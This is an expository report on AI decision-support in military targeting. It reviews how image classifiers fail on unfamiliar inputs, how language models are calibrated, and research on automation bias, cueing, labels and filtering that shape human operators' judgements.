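Li and colleagues tested this method and three similar ones on 14 image models. When they set the cut-off so that 95% of familiar images passed, on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed too. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 vehicles are of an unfamiliar kind. At these rates, the software would flag about 4 of them and let 6 through, and it would also flag about 50 of the 990 familiar ones. The operator would get about 54 warnings, about 4 of them justified.

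Li and colleagues argue that such methods measure the wrong thing. A low percentage means that no known label clearly fits best, which also happens with familiar images that show two things at once. Other methods use the features the network has learned to measure how far an image is from the training examples, but the network may never have learned the features that distinguish a new kind of object. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, which it represented much as it did cats. The distance method scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from familiar images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

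Adding a category for "anything else" does not reliably solve the problem. The researchers tried this with a model trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. It correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra category, but it failed with hamsters and mice. Training a model to be unsure about a wide range of odd images lowered its accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects in altered conditions. Larger models with more training data do better, although even the largest one tested could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images on a hard benchmark. Li and colleagues conclude that there is "no easy fix". Detectors may still catch many unfamiliar objects, but these results show that the absence of a warning is not a reliable sign that an object is familiar.

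Results are worse for software that must also locate the object. In tests by Montoya and colleagues, the methods correctly identified about 14% of unknown objects that resembled known categories, and between 3% and 9% of the least similar objects, depending on the method. Engineers can lower the detection threshold to find more unknown objects, but more doubtful boxes will also appear.

A system could also withhold its answer when its confidence is low. Lehmann and colleagues tried this under the heaviest simulated cloud, where average accuracy fell to 15%. The models still gave an answer almost every time because their confidence had stayed high. Another approach lets software adapt to new conditions during use. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li, 2026) compared several such methods and found that they had difficulty staying accurate on known classes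 while rejecting unknown ones.

Checks that do not depend on the network's confidence may be more promising. A radar operator always knows the angle from which an image was taken. Shaya proposes comparing it with the angles in the reference library for each candidate vehicle, and passing the image to an analyst when the difference is large. The experiments support such a rule, since accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Similar rules could cover the age of a map or the type of sensor. Such checks would have caught the Air Force recogniser's change of angle, but they work only for conditions that somebody thought to record, so a new kind of vehicle seen from a familiar angle would pass.

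### Language models in targeting software

Armed forces have begun adding large language models to these systems. ARI cites press reports that Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, was used in Maven during the 2026 war with Iran. Holland Michel expects such models might let a person coordinate many decision-support functions through a single chatbot.

Unlike a two-category classifier, a language model that can examine the picture of the harvester can write "possibly farm machinery" or request another view, because it is not limited to a short list of labels. But if it receives only the classifier's output, "military truck, 95%", nothing in its input indicates that the vehicle could be a harvester. A summary such as "one military truck is moving towards the front" then leaves out the percentage too.

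Language models also use softmax, to assign probabilities to the possible next words or parts of words. These probabilities concern the wording, so a false statement in a familiar form can score highly. Researchers have had some success in turning them into usable confidence figures. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.08 for a new method, compared with 0.14 for the raw probabilities, when the test questions were in different languages from those used for calibration. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, which improved calibration on two unfamiliar sets of questions, although errors remained. These experiments used questions with known answers, which intelligence analysts seldom have.

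Fluent answers may also hide weaknesses in the image recognition beneath them. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) proposes an assistant to help analysts with radar images. It builds on MSTAR, a public collection of images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used for decades. When Shaya blanked out the middle of the MSTAR images, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, a network still identified the right vehicle 73% of the time. An assistant trained on these images could also learn to rely on the background, and describe a tank in a full sentence based on the ground around it.

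Cummings considers generative AI, which includes language models, highly unsuitable for weapons, partly because it cannot reliably check its own work. Some of the evidence is out of date because it concerns the mathematics and spatial reasoning of GPT-4, a 2023 model, and current models are far better at mathematics. Better reasoning would help a model notice that two reports contradict each other, but it would help less when the records themselves are wrong, as they were before the 1999 embassy bombing in Belgrade.

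## What automation bias is and what it is not

An operator who sees "military truck, 91%" on the screen can go wrong in several ways, and researchers have separate names for them. Some names describe an action, some a habit of checking, and others a belief about the machine. Researchers often fail to distinguish them, which makes it hard to tell what an experiment measured or what would have prevented an error.

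### Errors, habits and beliefs

Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability and the other evidence warrant. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice. For example, a drone's software labels a farm lorry a military truck, and the operator approves the attack even though the video shows farm workers loading the lorry with hay. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, the software draws no box around an enemy tank plainly visible at the edge of the picture, and the operator lets a friendly convoy drive on towards it. Both examples show automation bias because the operator could see in the video that the software was wrong.

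If the video had shown only a dark rectangle, approving the attack would still have been a mistake, but not necessarily a case of automation bias. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) define operators as showing automation bias only if they could have recognised, with the effort and expertise the job requires, that some evidence contradicted the machine. A photograph that would take an hour to retrieve from an archive does not count as such evidence when the operator has a minute. Errors caused by an unreasonable workload can also fall outside the definition.

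Complacency means checking a machine less often than its reliability warrants. A complacent operator may never make an error, if the machine happens to be right whenever the operator isn't checking it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, quote an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tried the company's Autopilot driving system in 2016. He praised it and admitted that he had missed exits while immersed in emails and calls. Checking rarely is not always complacent, since the right amount of checking depends on how often the machine errs and how serious an error would be. Goddard, whose 2012 thesis surveyed research on decision support, notes that the literature never defined complacency well. Some researchers use the word to mean a failure to cross-check, others unawareness of danger, and others a deliberate saving of effort under heavy workload.

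Over-trust is the belief that a machine is more reliable than it is. An operator who thinks the software is right 99% of the time, when the true figure is 80%, over-trusts it even if orders require them to check every label. Conversely, a tired operator may think poorly of the software and still approve its labels.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is at least as reliable as the alternative. Suppose the software labels 90% of vehicles correctly and the operator, working alone, labels 75% correctly. After seeing the software make one error, the operator ignores it for the rest of the week and makes more mistakes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that an absence of automation bias does not imply aversion, because a person whose trust matches the machine's reliability shows neither. One operator could also show both,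 by accepting every label the software gives a vehicle and rejecting every label it gives a person.

People also defer to machines for reasons that have little to do with trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment software particularly reliable. They preferred to use it anyway because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Similarly, an officer might approve a label because refusing it requires a written explanation. Training that officer to judge labels better would not change the decision.

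### The founding experiments

Research on automation bias began with pilots. In 1992 Mosier, Palmer and Degani had pilots respond to an engine fire in a simulator, using a checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the other engine. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots with an automated checklist followed this advice, compared with 25% of those with a traditional one.

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick tested pilots of computerised aircraft in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only afterwards, so it may be that careful pilots both feel accountable and check more. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing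 expected warning signs that had never appeared, so operators' own accounts of why they believed a machine should be treated with caution.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students in a simple flight simulator used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, 100 events required a response. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

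| | Events | Average correct without the aid | Average correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Aid was wrong | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

(The 6.0 is the column total minus the other two figures.) Students with the aid followed its wrong instructions about two times in three. Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) told the industry that the gap between aided and unaided students should raise alarm about cockpit design. But that gap covers only the events at which the aid failed. Over the whole session, the aid added about 11 correct responses to its users' totals and took away about 6.

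Whether the aid is useful on balance depends on how often it fails. It failed at 12% of events. If it had failed at about 20% and the students had behaved the same way, it would no longer have been useful. A data gap can raise the failure rate past such a point without anyone changing the machine.

The aided students relied on the aid even when it failed, although on average they underestimated its reliability. It announced 94% of events, and their average guess was 81%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). Operators' estimates of a system's reliability may therefore reveal little about how they will use it.

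The participants were students earning course credit, and no lives were at stake. They could also check the aid against gauges they knew to be perfectly accurate, which few weapon operators can do. The experiment shows that people can neglect a good independent check, but not how they cope without one.

To find out why, Skitka's group ran a second experiment in which 144 students did a shorter version of the task, alone or in pairs. Neither working in pairs nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction affected either kind of error. Students who had learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

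The students may have looked at the gauges and preferred the computer, or never looked at all. To test which, the researchers gave 70 other students a written story in which a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports a fire in the first engine, while the gauges show that the second is failing. Each student made 18 choices, and the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges varied between 50% and 90%. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01, and most students followed whichever source was more reliable. Stories about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor also produced no overall preference for the computer.

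Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they do not look at the other evidence, not because they look and dismiss it. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data, since reading a story is much easier than flying a simulator. In the car and reactor stories, when one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing, students tended to side with the source that recommended acting, whether it was the computer or the gauges. In the simulator, the aid's wrong instructions always called for action, and the gauges usually implied that none was needed. Some of the commission errors may therefore reflect a preference for acting.

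### What later reviews found

Parasuraman and Manzey's influential 2010 review, as Jovchevski and colleagues summarise it, instead attributed both complacency and automation bias to over-trust. It also found more bias when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only helps with analysis, and when users are not told how confident it is in each case. Over-trust does not easily explain the students who underrated their aid, unless people can say they distrust a machine but trust it in practice. Parasuraman and Manzey noted that there was little evidence on whether people who make commission errors misjudge the contrary evidence or fail to take it in.

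Goddard's survey links automation bias to the user's experience and confidence. In one study she cites, doctors changed their diagnosis in 24% of the cases in which a decision-support system disagreed with them, and less often when they were sure of their first answer. In most studies she reviewed, people with more experience of a task relied less on automation. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite the 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, and a 2023 study in which wrong AI advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate.

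*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed experiments from several fields and linked automation bias to mental workload. The bias appeared even when people had a single task, such as reading a heart trace, although earlier researchers had thought of it as a problem of multitasking. The review found that the literature was fragmented and that few studies reported whether people with automated help did significantly worse than people without it. Without that comparison, researchers cannot separate errors the automation caused from errors people would have made anyway.

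*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell and others, 2017) compared wrong advice with no advice in an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors. Lyell and others expected interruptions and more complex cases to affect the rate of automation bias, but neither did, so the link with workload remains uncertain.

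More recent work has concentrated on people who have seen the contrary evidence and defer to the automation anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias, as distinct from the weak kind, in which people do not look at the evidence. Their main example of the strong kind is a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and others, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 aided estimates, the experts replaced their own answer with a contradictory one from the AI. The change improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 38 times. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. These experts had already examined the samples, so Skitka's explanation, that people fail to look, cannot account for their errors.

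In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and others, players of a game decided whether to cooperate with a stranger. Among players who had judged the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when given advice to do so that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias when a large language model gave them wrong diagnostic advice. The effect therefore extends beyond the alarms and gauges of the 1990s. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared military cadets with the public in one of the few tests of automation bias in a military setting.

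### The accuracy paradox

Lyell and Coiera also report in their review that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This finding is important for data gaps. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call it a paradox, because improving a machine can make its users worse at catching its mistakes. Someone who checks a thousand outputs and finds one error has little reason to check the next thousand as carefully.

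A more accurate machine can still be safer overall. Suppose one system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and its operators catch 60% of the errors, so that 40 get through. A better system is wrong in only 10 cases, and its operators, who have grown used to its being right, catch 20%. Eight errors get through. Now suppose both systems move to a region for which they lack training data, and each is wrong in 300 of 1,000 cases. If the operators keep their old habits, 120 errors get through with the first system and 240 with the second. (All these numbers are invented.)

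How long the old habits last depends on what operators learn about the errors. Goddard cites evidence that a continuous run of failures destroys trust, sometimes so completely that people reject the machine even on easy tasks, while isolated failures hardly reduce trust. An operator whose video ends at impact may not find out about either kind of failure. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a hypothetical medical equivalent, in which a usually reliable system is given a kind of image missing from its training data. It confidently predicts a low risk of cancer, and a busy clinician stops considering alternatives. The wrong prediction is convincing because the clinician has long seen the system make correct ones.

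### When believing the machine is reasonable

That clinician may have had good reasons to believe the system, which raises the question of when deference is a bias at all. Suppose an operator thinks, from earlier reports, that there is a 30% chance that a vehicle is military. The software labels it "military". The operator has read the test results and believes that the software detects 95% of military vehicles and mislabels 5% of civilian ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the correct new belief:

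(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.320 ≈ 89%

But suppose the vehicle is under a tarpaulin, the training data included no covered vehicles, and the software labels 95% of them military whether or not they are. The false-alarm rate is then also 95%, and the same formula gives 30%, which is what the operator believed before seeing the label. The operator should have kept that belief, because the label gave no information about whether the vehicle was military.

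Suppose 100 such cases involve 30 military vehicles and 70 civilian ones. Software that worked as tested would label 32 vehicles military, including three or four civilian ones. With the data gap, it would label 95 military, including 66 or 67 civilian ones. An operator who sees only one vehicle cannot tell whether the data gap is affecting the software, but someone who sees the totals might, because 95 military labels is far more than anyone expected on that road.

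The operator reasoned correctly from a false belief about the software. Ignoring evidence is a different mistake. Suppose a second camera angle shows a child climbing down from the cab, which is five times as likely if the vehicle is civilian as if it is military. The probability that the vehicle is military should fall from 89% to 62%, and an operator who stays at 89% has ignored evidence. An operator who knows that the software was never trained on covered vehicles but accepts the label anyway makes the same mistake.

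Whether the first operator is biased depends on what "reliability" means in the definition of automation bias. If it means the machine's actual reliability, everyone who believes an uninformative label is biased, however carefully they reason. If it means the reliability the operator had good reason to expect, this operator is not biased. Jovchevski and colleagues measure over-trust against what a machine can actually do, but hold that automation bias requires contrary evidence that the operator could access. On their account, the operator over-trusts the software but does not show automation bias. This description seems better because the operator weighed the evidence correctly and was wrong only about the software.

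Jovchevski and colleagues consider a related objection to their idea of strong automation bias: the pathologists who gave up correct answers may simply have had little confidence in themselves and good past experience with the AI, which would make deferring rational. They reply that a person's self-confidence does not determine whether trust matches a machine's abilities. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant is probably creditworthy but isn't confident, and an AI system rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with irregular incomes like this applicant's, and defers anyway. This officer does seem biased, but mainly because of knowing about the gap. Without that knowledge, deferring would look much more reasonable. The pathologists' 38 wrong reversals don't prove bias by themselves either, since people who follow good advice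 will sometimes make mistakes by following it. In the vehicle example, 11% of "military" labels are wrong even when the software performs exactly as tested.

Data gaps are common in war, so a prudent operator would not take a test result at face value, and one could also argue that this operator should have known better. But the right amount of scepticism varies widely with the chance of a gap. If the operator allows a 20% chance that the software is facing a gap like the one above, the correct belief after seeing the label is 64%. With a 1% chance, it is 87%. The screen does not show which is closer to the truth. People who hold test reports and records of past missions are better placed to estimate that chance.

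### Who should fix it

The name people give the error affects how they try to fix it. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) argues that words such as "complacency" and "over-reliance" imply that the operator is at fault, and so lead designers to rely on training and new procedures. Its evidence comes from breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on X-rays. The software helped some X-ray readers with some cases and led others to miss cancers, and it did so even among readers who said they distrusted it.

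One proposed mechanism is "normative reliance", which means responding to the software as a rational person would. Readers learn that an area without a mark rarely contains cancer, so they search unmarked areas less closely. They also know that a clinic cannot recall every patient, so they may demand stronger signs before recalling someone whom the software has not marked. Both habits can reduce missed cancers overall and still cause readers to miss a particular cancer they would have found unaided. Telling them to be less complacent would not address the cause, and might make them worse at the rest of the job.

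Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita trace automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. They also describe how the British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 branch managers because of faulty accounting software. Despite substantial evidence that the software's figures were wrong, people accepted them and preferred the unlikely explanation that hundreds of managers were thieves. Better reasoning by the people who read the figures would have helped, because the contrary evidence was available.

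Training would not help the operator with the covered vehicle. If testers knew about the gap in testing and their report never reached the operator, the failure lies with whoever should have passed it on. If the software could have detected that the vehicle was covered but the display left this out, the designers can fix the display. If nobody knew about the gap, nobody could have warned the operator, and the remaining options are to test more widely or keep the weapon out of untested conditions. Training might, however, help an operator who ignored the child climbing down from the cab.

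Warning operators about an automated aid's errors can make them trust it too much or too little. Jovchevski and colleagues describe experiments by Dzindolet and others in which explaining why an aid might err increased participants' trust in it, even though the researchers had told them that it made twice as many errors as they did. A vague warning can have the opposite effect. Goddard cites research in which distrust of one function of an automated component spread to its other functions, so an operator who hears only that the software is sometimes wrong might also reject reliable labels. Skitka's research with written stories suggests that people can use reliability figures sensibly when they see them beside each source. For covered vehicles, the operator would need a separate figure showing that the software labels 95% of them military, whether or not they are.

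## How a machine's output changes what an operator sees

To check a label against the video, an operator needs to form their own impression of the video, but the label often appears at the same time. Suppose a drone's camera shows seven people in a field. Six are bent over, hoeing, and the seventh is walking along the edge with a long, thin object on his shoulder. The software draws a box around him and labels him "armed". The object is a hoe, but the software's training pictures included many rifles and no hoes, and the video is too coarse to show the blade.

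When software draws a box around a person on the screen, the box may affect where the operator looks, and the label "armed" may affect what the operator takes the person to be. If the software also filters the display, it determines who appears on the screen. These effects occur before the operator decides whether to approve an attack.

### Where the operator looks

In psychology, a cue is a mark that directs attention to something. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested cues on 16 people, eight of them Army personnel. Participants searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain displayed on the walls of the room where they sat. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, but never towards a soldier. On one trial in ten, the scene also contained a nuclear device close to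 a tank or a soldier. No arrow pointed to the device, although participants knew that reporting it took priority and it stood out from the background more than the other targets did.

Participants found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. They missed the nuclear device on 28% of trials when it was near an uncued soldier, and on 47% when it was near a tank cued by an arrow. Yeh and colleagues concluded that the arrow drew attention to the tank and away from everything else. The arrows were always right, so the extra misses did not come from following an incorrect cue.

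Another possible explanation is that the cue shortened the search without narrowing anyone's attention during it. Each trial ended when the participant reported one target. The arrow led people to a tank quickly, while a soldier took longer to find, which left more time to come across the device. Either explanation could lead to much the same result for an operator looking for something to attack, because that search may also stop at the first good target.

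Yeh and Wickens later had 16 military personnel fly a simulated drone and look for camouflaged targets (*Display signaling in augmented reality*, 2001). Cues again helped people find expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the cues were only 75% reliable. The accuracy paradox therefore also seems to apply to where people look.

Surgeons' displays can have a similar effect. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, describes an experiment in which image guidance made participants faster and more precise at a surgical task. Nine of the ten people without guidance noticed an unexpected surgical clip, compared with 14 of the 40 who had guidance. The groups were too small to rank the four kinds of guidance display. But people who had the guidance on a separate screen did no better than most of those who saw it laid over the scene, so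 visual clutter from the overlay probably doesn't fully explain the effect.

A larger experiment with soldiers found no such drawback. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), 40 active-duty US soldiers guarded a checkpoint in virtual reality. They had to judge from the camouflage pattern whether an approaching soldier was friend or enemy, and report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. They reported about 87% of the civilians, and did about equally well whether the software marked the approaching soldier with a yellow box, a soft glow or nothing.

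The researchers list several reasons their test may have been too easy. The civilian moved continuously, could appear in only four places, and turned up on about 80% of trials, so nobody was surprised. The software also wrongly marked three or four passers-by at a time, which may have led the soldiers to disregard it. Finally, the boxes did not help the soldiers spot the approaching figure any sooner, which suggests that they drew no extra attention to the figure and so were unlikely to take attention away from anything else.

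Expectation also seems to explain a result in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018). The 140 participants, all civilians, had unlimited time to click on every tank in a series of grassland scenes. For some, the software left real tanks unmarked. This did no measurable harm, even when the software missed three in four, because people searched for longer and found the tanks. They had practised with a system that missed most tanks, so they knew to look for themselves. An operator who is unaware of a data gap has no such reason to search for longer.

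The icons above houses harmed performance more. People who saw them missed more of the real tanks, even though every tank had a correct icon, and spent less time on each scene as the number of false icons grew. Overall, they were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people whose software left tanks unmarked. Yet the two groups reported similar trust in their systems, so asking operators how much they trust a display may not reveal that it is making them worse at their task.

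Cues can also direct attention to things an operator has neglected. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), 25 military students supervised simulated drones while a system tracked their gaze and highlighted events they had missed. The students performed better than in a session without the cues, although 88% did not notice the cues.

The drone's software has drawn a box around only one of the seven people in the field. The other six are hoeing the soil in plain view, and they are the best evidence of what the seventh is carrying. An operator who keeps watching the man in the box may never look at the others long enough to see what they are doing.

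### What the operator takes the object to be

Even an operator who examines the man closely has to decide what the long object is. Anchoring and confirmation bias can both affect that decision. Anchoring is when a first answer or number influences a person's later estimate, typically because the person starts from it and adjusts too little. Confirmation bias is favouring evidence that fits what one already believes, or reading unclear evidence as if it did.

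Researchers have measured the influence of labels most directly with faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some first saw a decision, attributed to either a computer or a human, about whether the faces belonged to the same person. These decisions influenced the volunteers' ratings. The supposed source made no difference, so people in this task were not deferring to machines in particular. The players in Klingbeil's game, by contrast, changed their behaviour only for advice labelled as coming from an AI.

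It is reasonable for a label to influence an operator to some extent, since a label from a decent system is evidence. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early face-matching experiment in which a fictitious algorithm was right on 60% of trials, wrong on 20% and undecided on 20%, so when it gave an answer, it was right three times in four. But participants followed the labels even when the experimenters had told them to ignore the labels, which suggests that they could not easily disregard a label once they had read it.

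A machine's label influences people more when they can see less. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that people relied more on the algorithm's decision when masks hid part of the face. This is worrying for data gaps because the same poor picture, such as one too coarse to show the blade of a hoe, can both mislead the software and leave the operator more dependent on it.

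An operator can also count a label twice. Suppose the label "armed" justifies odds of 4 to 1 (80%) that a man has a rifle. The video is too coarse to distinguish a rifle from a hoe, so it should not change those odds. But because the operator has seen the label, they think the object looks like a rifle, and they treat the video as independent evidence that is twice as likely if the man has a rifle than if he doesn't. Their odds rise to 8 to 1 (89%), even though their impression of the video came from the label.

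Sharkey (2018), a roboticist who campaigns for human control of weapons, offers a broader explanation of such errors in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. The explanation draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic reasoning and slow, deliberate reasoning. People reasoning automatically settle on one answer without searching for others. They link fragments of information into a story, inferring causes and intentions, and they readily accept a suggestion and look for evidence that supports it. They also build the story from the evidence in front of them without considering what might be missing, which Kahneman sums up as "what you see is all there is".

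Two of Sharkey's examples closely resemble the man in the field. An observer who sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck may mistake the rakes for rifles. An observer may also correctly identify a rifle but think the man firing it is hostile, until a quick look around shows that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats.

An operator watching the drone feed might form a story in which the man is armed, has left the group, and has stopped beside a ditch to take up a position. The details fit together, and nothing in the scene shows that the software was never trained to recognize a hoe, so the story seems complete. The operator could notice the gap only by asking what else would look like this from above.

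Sharkey's prediction that automatic reasoning "will be certain" about an ambiguous target is too strong. It comes from a short primer based on general psychology. The soldiers at the virtual checkpoint judged a figure at an average distance of 33 metres when its camouflage was clear, but let it come to within 22 metres when the camouflage was an almost even mixture of the two patterns. They evidently noticed the ambiguity and used the time they had to resolve it. Sharkey's account allows for this, since deliberate reasoning can override automatic reasoning when people have enough time and attention. The danger is therefore greatest when operators are rushed or distracted.

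The same soldiers misjudged 31% of friendly figures and 15% of enemies, so they tended to see a threat even though the boxes did not indicate which side anyone was on. A label such as "armed" would reinforce that tendency in people guarding a checkpoint. Expectations can also mislead people without a wrong label, as may have happened in 1988, when some of the crew of the USS Vincennes reported that a climbing airliner was descending towards them.

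*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* distinguishes correspondence, meaning that a judgement matches the facts, from coherence, meaning that the pieces of information fit together. A pilot relies on correspondence when looking out of the window to work out where the aircraft is. In a cockpit full of instruments, the paper argues, checking for coherence can also lead to accurate judgements. If two instruments disagree, something is wrong. But the box around the man, the label and the entry in a target list all come from one video, so they will agree whether or not he has a rifle.

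### Which options appear at all

Ranking and filtering can restrict the operator's view further. Sharkey considers ranked target lists particularly risky because people may accept the first entry unless they have time to deliberate. The operator can still see and choose the other entries on a ranked list, unlike any that a filter has removed.

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, is about possibilities that never reach the operator's screen. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, writes that "what the model elevates becomes the decision" and describes a commander whose aircraft have minutes of fuel left when an AI system highlights a single building. The system has already discarded the alternatives, so the commander can only approve or refuse the one that remains.

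Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias. In automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the commander may weigh all the visible options well, but the system did not show the right one. Teaching people to be sceptical of recommendations may help with automation bias, but doubting a visible target does not reveal the alternatives that were missing. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show competing hypotheses, other targets or its own uncertainty.

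The distinction is useful, but Talbert's main first-hand example does not fit it neatly, because an AI system hid evidence that an analyst could still recover. In a training exercise, the system monitored hotel cameras for members of the opposing team. One of them left by a side exit, head lowered and wearing a simple disguise. The software did not recognise the person and ranked that camera's feed below those with more confident matches. After another sensor suggested that someone had left, the analyst rewound the footage and recognised the person's uneven gait.

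If the analyst had never looked, the mistake would have resembled an omission error. A mistake like this seems to count as automation bias only if the operator could reasonably have reached the missing material. Neglecting footage can be automation bias when it is one click away and there is time to watch it, but if the sensor sent only the clips in which the software found something, the operator had no other footage to check. Many real cases will fall in between, where other material is technically available but nobody has time to open it.

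Some filtering is unavoidable because no one can watch the feeds of fifty drones. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, observes that complex systems have increasingly shielded people from large amounts of data, partly by design, and that reducing the mental load on decision-makers is one of AI's main benefits. Human staff also filter what commanders see, and Talbert acknowledges that the problem is older than AI. But a commander can ask a staff officer what else was considered, whereas software allows this only if its designers kept the discarded options and gave the user a way to see them. Talbert supports the triage trap with examples and argument, not an experiment, so it remains unclear how often filtering removes an option that a commander would have chosen.

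Talbert writes mostly about missing targets and hypotheses, but a filter can also remove evidence about the target that remains. Suppose the drone's display shows only people whom the software has labelled armed. The six workers disappear because their hoes point at the ground and do not resemble rifles. The operator now sees one man with a long object on an otherwise empty map. The display omits both the explanation "farm worker" and the people who would have suggested it, so looking harder at the screen would not help.

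### Whether perception itself changes

An operator who approves the attack might say afterwards, "I could see it was a rifle." This could accurately describe what the operator saw, because the label made the object look like a rifle. Or the object may have looked like an indistinct line, and the label made the operator more willing to call it a rifle.

Operators' own accounts cannot settle whether a machine's output changed what they saw. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which Mosier and colleagues studied pilots' responses to a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. Those who falsely remembered other warning signs may have misperceived the instruments during the flight, or they may have filled in the memory afterwards to make sense of what they had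 done.

Eye tracking provides better evidence about attention. *Errors in visual search* distinguishes search failures, in which a person's gaze never came near the missed target, from recognition failures, in which the person looked at the target and still missed it. The method is limited because people also see things out of the corner of the eye. The soldiers at the virtual checkpoint reported 72% of the civilians they never looked at directly.

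For interpretation, researchers can use signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to give one of the answers. Suppose operators watch 100 clips of men with rifles and 100 of men with hoes, first without labels and then with "armed" on every clip. The standard measure of their ability to tell the two apart is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

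Here the hit rate is the share of rifles that operators call rifles, and the false-alarm rate is the share of hoes they call rifles. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The results in the table are invented.

| | Rifles called rifles | Hoes called rifles | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 80 | 20 | 1.7 |
| Label makes operators readier to answer "rifle" | 93 | 40 | 1.7 |
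| Label makes operators worse at telling them apart | 80 | 40 | 1.1 |

If d′ falls, operators are getting less information from the video, perhaps because they have stopped examining it. If d′ stays at 1.7 while both counts rise, they are still using the video but need less evidence before they answer "rifle". Their perception may still have changed, because both counts would rise in the same way if the label made every long object look slightly more like a rifle.

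Psychologists studying a similar mistake have debated whether it lies in what people see or in how they respond. In the weapon identification task, participants briefly see a Black or a white man's face and then have to say whether an object is a gun or a tool. They are more likely to mistake a tool for a gun after seeing a Black face. Laukenmann, in a psychology dissertation, found that the difference came mainly from response bias, a greater readiness to answer "gun". Knafelc, in a philosophy thesis, argues that at least some of these errors are visual illusions, in which the person sees a gun. Laukenmann's conclusion rests on experiments designed to separate response bias from misperception, while Knafelc proposes a model of how the illusions might arise. Both studies are about racial stereotypes, and a machine's label may work differently.

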